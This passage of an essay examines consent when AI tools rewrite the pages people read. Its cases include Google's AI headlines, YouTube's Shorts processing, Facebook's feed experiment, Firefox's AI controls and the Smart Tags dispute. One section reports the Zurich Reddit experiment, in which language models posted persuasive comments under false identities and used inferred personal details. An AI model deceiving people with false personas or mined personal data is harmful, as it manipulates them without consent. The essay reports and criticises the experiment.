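The second item matters because a guest who is told only about the choice could think that nothing had left the computer. The extension can write the first two items from its own records. It can't check how long ExampleCo keeps the text, so the company's promise about that should go behind the link, under the company's name. "Delete now" should also warn that the guest will no longer be able to switch between the two versions.

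The last line isn't a question, and the guest can ignore it and continue booking. If the guest turns sharing on, the extension should show an example of what it will send. For this revert, the example might contain the two versions of the line and the word "reverted", but no name, dates or page address.

### What European law requires

Two sets of EU rules apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the handling of personal data, and the ePrivacy Directive covers storing or reading information on someone's device.

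Under the ePrivacy rules, a company needs consent to store or read information on a user's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. An undo log probably qualifies for this exception because the original-view toggle can't work without it. Uploading the log to find out which edits are popular probably requires consent, even if the company would find the results useful.

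The GDPR forbids processing personal data without one of six lawful bases. Kochar and colleagues explain that consent is the most common. A contract is another, and it may well cover sending the hotel page to a server at the guest's request. It wouldn't automatically cover reusing the page for training, because the regulation also limits companies to the purposes for which they collected the data. If the maker relies on consent for that new purpose, the consent must be freely given, specific and informed. Withdrawing it must also be as easy as giving it, so a reader who turned sharing on with one click shouldn't have to write an email to turn it off.

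Data minimisation requires companies to use only the personal data they need for a given purpose. Kochar and colleagues object that companies define their purposes so broadly, for example as "improving services", that almost any data seems necessary. They propose judging necessity by the task the user authorised. A tool asked to simplify booking terms would then need the terms but not the guest's name. They acknowledge that it can be difficult to work out what a loosely worded request requires. For example, "Make this page simpler" could plausibly cover everything on the page.

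The GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and some page edits involve such data. A log that shows which clinic's pages someone simplified could fall under these rules even if the person never mentioned an illness. Pages can also contain other people's data. Some assistants in Vekaria's audit collected whole email threads, and the reader who asked for a summary couldn't consent for everyone who wrote in them.

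If a log stays on the reader's computer and the maker can't access it, the GDPR imposes few or no duties on the reader, because it exempts purely personal use. The maker also avoids most of the duties of holding the data.

### The cost of more notices

The obvious objection to another notice is that people already see too many, and one more will teach them to click without reading. Böhme and Köpsell found signs of this habit in 2010, when they varied a consent dialog for about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more often when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. They had chosen to install the tool, so indifference to privacy probably doesn't explain the result.

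Kochar and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on notices and choices. They say that nobody can weigh the risks of every company they deal with, and that much of the harm becomes visible only after companies have combined data over time. Many consent screens also use deceptive patterns. A notice from the page tool adds to the load, because the hotel may already be showing the guest a cookie banner, and the guest also needs to notice the £14 of insurance in the change summary.

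This objection is strong against asking about every edit, but weaker against a log that stays closed until the reader opens it. It also gives makers a reason to collect less, since they have very little to disclose if their tool discards its undo log and uploads nothing. The draft notice could appear in full after the first revert, then shrink to an icon and return only if the extension begins to send something new.

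A setting that applies everywhere would spare people more of these decisions. With Global Privacy Control, a browser sends every site a signal that its user opts out of the sale and sharing of personal information. California's rules give the signal legal force and require every browser to include it from 2027. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because it relied on companies to honor it voluntarily. Global Privacy Control would still leave a gap for page tools, because a toolmaker that trained its own model on readers' reverts might be neither selling nor sharing them.

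## What counts as consent to an altered page

A guest who tells an extension to make hotel pages simpler has agreed to something, but probably not to losing the exception for prepaid rates. How far the agreement goes depends on what the guest knew when giving it. (Consent to having one's choices recorded is a separate matter, since a tool can alter a page without recording anything.)

### Knowing, refusing and withdrawing

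The usual conditions of consent come from medicine and from research on people. The Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American rules on such research, requires researchers to inform participants, make sure they understand, and let them decide freely. The rules also let participants leave at any time. For a web page, this gives three conditions:

1. The reader knows what the tool will do to the page.
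2. The reader can refuse at a bearable cost.
3. The reader can withdraw later, and the changes then stop.

Consent to an altered page can't require knowing every change. A surgeon has to mention the risks that could change a patient's mind, but not describe every stitch. By the same standard, a reader who asks for a simpler page should know that the tool may cut conditions from a contract, but doesn't need to hear about every comma.

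A generative model makes consent harder, because neither the reader nor the tool's maker knows beforehand which words it will cut. The reader can agree in advance only to a kind of change, preferably with limits, such as "shorten the descriptions, but leave prices, conditions and tick boxes alone". Ordinary code has to enforce those limits, because the model might mistake a condition for a description.

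Readers can usually refuse an altered page with little loss, because they still have the original. But someone who can't read the original's language, or whose screen reader can't make sense of its layout, has no other usable page. That person can still consent to the alterations, as patients can consent to surgery when it is the only treatment, but the tool's maker shouldn't treat continued use as approval of every edit.

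Withdrawal depends on memory. A reader can't switch off an extension that they have forgotten installing.

### From a request to a silent edit

Tools and platforms mostly use one of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the reader knows beforehand | Refusal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for each change | The exact edit, if the tool shows it first | Easy | Easy until the reader acts on the page |
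| A standing instruction | The kind of edit | Easy at the start | Easy for readers who remember the instruction |
| A default with an off switch | Whatever the maker announced | Only for readers who find the switch | The same |
| Silent alteration | Nothing | Impossible | Impossible |

A request for each change comes closest to full consent, but much depends on how the tool carries it out. If the guest types "hide the insurance offer", the guest presumably doesn't want insurance. A tool that hides the box but leaves it ticked follows the request literally, and the guest buys the insurance anyway. Showing the exact edit before making it helps if people look at it, but many students in the PageGuide experiment seem not to have done so.

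A standing instruction, such as "always hide urgency messages", spares the reader those lists. But the same instruction can produce different edits if the hotel redesigns its page or the maker replaces the model behind the extension. After a change of model, the tool could reasonably ask for consent again and show a few examples of the new model's edits.

When a browser alters pages by default, the reader hasn't agreed to anything, and the maker infers agreement because the setting is still on. EU consumer law already restricts that inference. A trader who charges for an optional extra because the customer didn't untick a box must refund the payment. This would cover the hotel's £14 insurance, at least for a guest who knew to claim. It would be odd to hold a browser's edits to a much lower standard than the hotel's tick box when the edits can cost more.

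Silent alteration fails all three conditions, and many of the shoppers in the Aachen studies disliked it even when it worked in their favour. But browsers pick fonts, mobile networks compress pictures and email services hide spam without asking, and few people feel wronged. They expect these changes and would rarely act differently if they learned of one. It seems fair to judge AI edits by the same test, which would allow a slightly larger typeface but not the omission of an exception.

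### Whether an undo button can replace asking

Makers have good reason to prefer undo to asking first. Undo doesn't interrupt readers, and they learn much more from seeing the simplified page than from a question such as "May I simplify this page?" Someone who sees the new layout, notices the button that restores the old one and keeps reading has made a better-informed choice than someone who clicked "Allow" based on a description.

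Agency law has a similar idea called ratification. If an agent buys something without authority, the person the agent represents can approve the purchase afterwards and is then bound by it. But the approval generally counts only if that person knew the important facts. Likewise, a reader who never learned that the tool had cut four words hasn't ratified the cut by not pressing undo.

An undo button therefore meets the third condition of consent, withdrawal, but can't meet the first. It can stand in for prior consent when the page marks the change, the reader sees the mark before acting, and going back loses nothing. Restyling the hotel page meets those terms. Hiding "Only 2 rooms left" could meet them if the tool left a placeholder, though the guest might lose the room after even a short delay. The tool should ask before changing the cancellation line or the insurance box, or leave them alone,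 because the guest may discover an error only after paying.

### Google's headlines

Google's AI headlines are the best-documented case of AI rewording what people read without asking readers or publishers. Most appeared in Discover, an article feed shown beside the home screen on many Android phones. In December 2025 Google described the headlines as a small experiment. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* gives the example of an Ars Technica article warning readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a console. Discover incorrectly titled it "Steam Machine price revealed".

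CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes another case, in which Discover promoted a PCMag article under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" when the article reported the opposite.

In January 2026 Google reclassified its AI headline rewriting from an experiment to a feature because it "performs well for user satisfaction". heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) points out that Google has not explained how it measured this. Even a sound measure of satisfaction would be a poor substitute for consent, because a reader who likes a headline believing that PCMag wrote it hasn't formed a view on whether Google should be writing it.

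Google denies that it has changed anyone's headline. In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'*, it describes the AI title as the heading of an overview drawn from several sites, "not a rewrite of an individual article headline." The cards' design partly supports this. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that a card with an AI title has up to three publishers' icons at the top and text such as "Android Authority +11", and lacks the usual Follow button. Tapping that text opens a list of the articles with their own headlines.

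But the card also shows a large picture from the first publisher on the list, and tapping it opens that publisher's article. Readers would need to know what a missing Follow button means to realise that the publisher didn't write the card's title. Google put the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" behind a "See more" button. Most people glance at a headline and scroll on, so only those who were already curious see the notice.

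In March 2026 Google confirmed a second test, this time in ordinary search results. The Verge, a technology news site, had run a headline in which the writer complained that a "cheat on everything" AI tool had not helped with cheating. Google shortened it to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool", which omits the complaint and reads like an advertisement for the product. The test gave readers no notice, and publishers could not opt out, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*.

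Google had changed titles in search results for years before this. One analysis of more than 80,000 pages, cited by Search Engine Journal, found that it had replaced 61% of their titles. Google has a reasonable case for matching a title to what the person searched for, and publishers often write one headline for their site and another for search. But the older systems followed rules and picked existing wording, such as the page's heading or the text of links to it, while the new titles included wording that appeared nowhere in the article.

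Google told The Verge that anything it launched from the search test would not use a generative model, and in April it told CJR that it had no plans to roll the test out. It made no such promise about Discover.

### What publishers can now refuse

In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that lets a site opt out of its generative AI search features. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* lists "AI Overviews in Discover" among those features. If the AI titles really are headings for those overviews, the switch should remove a publisher's articles from beneath the titles, but the announcement doesn't mention headlines.

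In the same month, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made such controls compulsory for what Google shows people in the UK. CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) says the aim is to let publishers make "properly informed and meaningful decisions", which is close to a definition of consent. The binding text, *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, forbids Google to penalise sites that opt out and requires it to take reasonable steps to attribute their content clearly and accurately. Most of the notice came into force on 3 December 2026, and controls for single pages follow in March 2027. The notice doesn't mention headlines either, although a title that reverses the article's meaning is hardly accurate attribution.

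The consequences of refusing are still unclear. When a site opts out, Google's AI search features stop linking to it as well as using its text. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (2026) reports tracking data showing that when American searches for trending news returned Top Stories, a row of news links, the row was inside an AI Overview 15.5% of the time. Opting out may remove a publisher from those rows too, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

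Discover supplied roughly 68% of the traffic that more than 400 publishers got from Google, according to another analysis. A publisher in that position can opt out, but may depend too heavily on the traffic to do so. Competition researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies (a former Google employee) argue that an opt-out is ineffective for this kind of reason.

Publishers hold all these controls. A reader who would rather see the original headlines has to open each list of articles, and even then the source links may not work. In October, they stopped working on some of Discover's AI summaries. A Google executive blamed a bug in an experiment that Google had since turned off (Southern, 2026, *Google: Disabled Discover Clicks Were A Bug In An Experiment*).

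### YouTube's sharper videos

YouTube made a comparable change to videos in 2025. Creators noticed that some of their Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, looked oddly smooth in some places and too sharp in others. Two musicians with large channels, Rick Beato and Rhett Shull, complained publicly. In August a YouTube representative confirmed an experiment that removed blur and noise from selected Shorts. YouTube had not told the creators or their viewers about it.

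YouTube said the software used traditional machine learning, not generative AI, and processed videos much as a modern phone does when recording. The processing is comparable, but people choose their phone and see its results before they post, while these creators had no such choice or preview of YouTube's changes. Shull worried that viewers would think the videos were AI fakes and trust the channel less.

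YouTube promised an opt-out, and when it announced AI upscaling for low-resolution videos that autumn, it kept the original files, labelled the enhanced versions and let creators decline. Nothing about the first experiment seems to have made these steps difficult, so YouTube could have taken them before starting it.

### Experiments on people who did not know

Researchers have also changed what people read to measure the effect. Most of the people in a Facebook study published in 2014 never learned that they were in it. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of some of the 689,003 people in the study. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out.

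Kramer, Guillory and Hancock ran a study that reduced the number of positive or negative posts people saw on Facebook. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about one word in a thousand. Cutting negative posts had a similarly tiny effect in the other direction. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. The journal's editors later published an expression of concern about this.

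Facebook users who accepted a filter meant to find interesting posts hadn't agreed to a test of whether the filter could lower their mood. They didn't know about the test, and they could avoid it only by leaving Facebook. The arguments in the study's defence deserve consideration, but they don't establish consent. Facebook already left most posts out of people's feeds, no version of the feed was neutral, and the effect was too small for anyone to feel. Telling people about the test might also have changed what they wrote.

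From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote more than 1,000 comments for these accounts. Some were written under a false identity, such as that of a rape survivor, and others used personal details that a model had inferred from the past posts of the person being answered.

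In the researchers' draft results, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as the human baseline. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its members learned of the experiment only when the moderators announced it in April 2025. The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it, and argued that people would have behaved differently had they known about the experiment. They had told one model that the users had given informed consent. After the protests, they decided not to publish.

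Piccardi and colleagues tested a similar kind of influence with people who had agreed to it. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X joined a ten-day experiment and installed a browser extension. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them up or down the feed.

People who saw fewer of these posts ended up about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more ended up about two points colder. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The results appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

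These participants knew they were in a study and that its software was changing their feed. They couldn't know which posts it was moving, because knowing would probably have spoiled the result, so they consented to a kind of change rather than to each change, as a reader does when giving a standing instruction. They could also remove the extension. Consent mattered more than it would for a tool that only calmed the feed, since few of the people who were shown more hostile posts would have asked for them.

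Asking for consent can bias a study's results, because people who agree to install a researcher's extension may differ from those who don't, and knowing about a study can change behaviour. But the experiment undermines the claim that research on altered feeds has to be secret. It found a measurable effect with fewer than 1% as many people as Facebook used, and without X's cooperation.

### When almost nobody uses the switch

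Mozilla added a settings panel called AI controls to Firefox after its plans for AI in the browser drew an angry reaction. According to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, one switch blocks all current and future AI features, and separate switches cover translation, suggested tab groups, key points in link previews and other features.

Blocking features that don't exist yet is safer than accepting them in advance, even if it may look like deciding without information. A person who refuses an unknown change keeps the page they had, rather than risking one they didn't want.

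In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned off all the AI and 3% turned off particular features. Mozilla's chief executive reports these figures in Enzor-DeMeo (2026), *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, and warns against concluding from them that people love AI. The figures can be read in at least three ways.

The anger may have come from a small, loud group, while everyone else found the features useful or harmless. In support of this, people were more likely to switch off features that felt close to generative AI than ones like translation, so those who found the panel seem to have chosen with some care. A Pew survey suggests wider objection, with 59% of Americans lacking confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly, but people can distrust the industry and still like having a page translated.

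Perhaps few users knew about the panel, which is in the browser's settings, where many people never look. The published figures don't include how many saw it. If the two groups don't overlap, 4% of users switched something off. That would be one in twenty of those who knew about the panel if 80% of users knew, but half of them if only 8% did. The first would suggest contentment and the second widespread objection, and Mozilla's figures are consistent with both.

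Perhaps few people bothered to change the setting. Defaults strongly affect what people do even when much more is at stake than a browser feature. In a 2001 study of an American company's pension plan, the economists Madrian and Shea found that 86% of new employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, against 49% of an earlier group who had to sign up. Many of these employees would evidently have kept whichever arrangement they were given. Someone who mildly dislikes AI suggestions is unlikely to go through a settings menu to turn them off.

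Mozilla could test these readings by showing a random sample of users the panel with nothing selected and asking them to choose. If about 4% still declined, the first reading would be right. If 40% did, the low figures would come from ignorance or inertia. Without such a test, the figures don't establish that 96% of users consented. They are also weak evidence about consent to altered pages, because apart from translation, most of the features Mozilla lists add something beside the page without changing its text.

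Enzor-DeMeo concludes that having a way out matters most to people, even if they rarely take it. That is plausible, but it probably depends on the way out being easy to see and clearly labelled.

In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a switch in Edge Canary, an early version of its browser, meant to turn off AI features that run on the user's own device. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI*, found it unclear exactly what the switch turns off. If it leaves on features that use Microsoft's servers, users could believe they had turned off the AI and read altered text with less suspicion than before.

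### The author's claim

A reader's consent, even when full, does not cover whoever wrote the page. A hotel, for example, may object to changes to its page that a guest is happy with. People have argued about this on the web before.

In 2001 Microsoft tested Smart Tags in its Internet Explorer 6 browser. The browser recognised certain words on any page, gave them a dotted underline and attached a menu of links. Critics often cited the example of a Travelocity page about the French city of Nice, where the browser would link the word "Nice" to Expedia, Microsoft's own travel site. The web design magazine A List Apart objected that Microsoft would gain "the ability to edit any page on the web without the author's knowledge."

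Reynar (2026), who helped create Smart Tags, recounts the dispute over them in *The last time the web decided who owns a page, I lost*. Microsoft let web authors opt a page out by adding a line of code called `MSSmartTagsPreventParsing`. This did not satisfy them, and Microsoft dropped the feature from the browser in June 2001.

Google revived the idea in February 2005 with AutoLink, a browser toolbar feature that turned ISBNs into links to Amazon, street addresses into links to Google Maps and parcel tracking numbers into links to the carrier. Web authors protested again, and one asked for an opt-out tag like Microsoft's.

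Reynar quotes a blog commenter who defended AutoLink at the time. The commenter argued that Google changes nothing by itself, because the user chooses the feature, and that readers have always adjusted pages to suit themselves by enlarging the type, turning off images, blocking pop-ups, translating the text or having software read it aloud. Reynar recalls that this persuaded nobody, and that the authors' principle that a page belongs to its publisher "all the way to the reader's eye" held for nearly twenty years.

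That seems too strong. Ad blockers, reader modes and browser translation all spread during those years, and all alter pages without the author's permission. In 2001, page authors defeated only a large company's attempt to use its browser to place links of its own choosing in other people's work.

Readers have a strong case for altering a page without its publisher's consent when they choose the change themselves. The altered page exists only on their screen, the publisher's copy stays the same, and publishers have never fully controlled how their pages look on other people's devices. For a reader with poor sight, changing the page may be the only way to use it. If an opt-out tag could block readers' own tools, manipulative shops would add it to every page that has a fake countdown timer.

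Authors have a good case too, because their name stays on the altered page. A journalist whose article gains a false figure, or a hotel whose terms lose an exception, gets blamed for a change that someone else's software made. Copyright law in many countries lets authors object to distortions that harm their reputation. Some publishers also claim rights in the page's code. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent a case about an ad blocker back to a lower court, because it couldn't rule out that altering the browser's version of a page infringed the publisher's copyright.

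An American ruling in August 2026 gave readers' tools some legal support. Amazon had tried to use anti-hacking laws to stop Perplexity's AI assistant from shopping on its site at customers' request. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the user "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Reynar sees this as the same argument the commenter made in 2005. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

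The ruling is narrower than Reynar's comparison suggests. It concerns access to a site, not changes to its pages, and the court limited it to the facts of the case. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. The reasoning also depends on the user having given the assistant a task, so it gives little support for a browser that rewrites pages by default, and less for a platform that rewrites them before they reach the user.

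Both sides' best arguments are compatible if the reader asked for the change, knows about it and keeps it to their own screen. The author then has little reason to object, because nobody mistakes the altered words for the author's. The objection becomes strong again once the reader forwards the page or forgets the edit. Google's headlines never met these conditions, because the company chose the words and showed them to people who thought a publisher had written them.

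Readers are free to alter their own view of a page, but they may be bound by terms they didn't see as a result. If a hotel's page displayed an exception for prepaid rates, the hotel can probably hold a guest to it, even if the guest's browser extension changed or removed that sentence.
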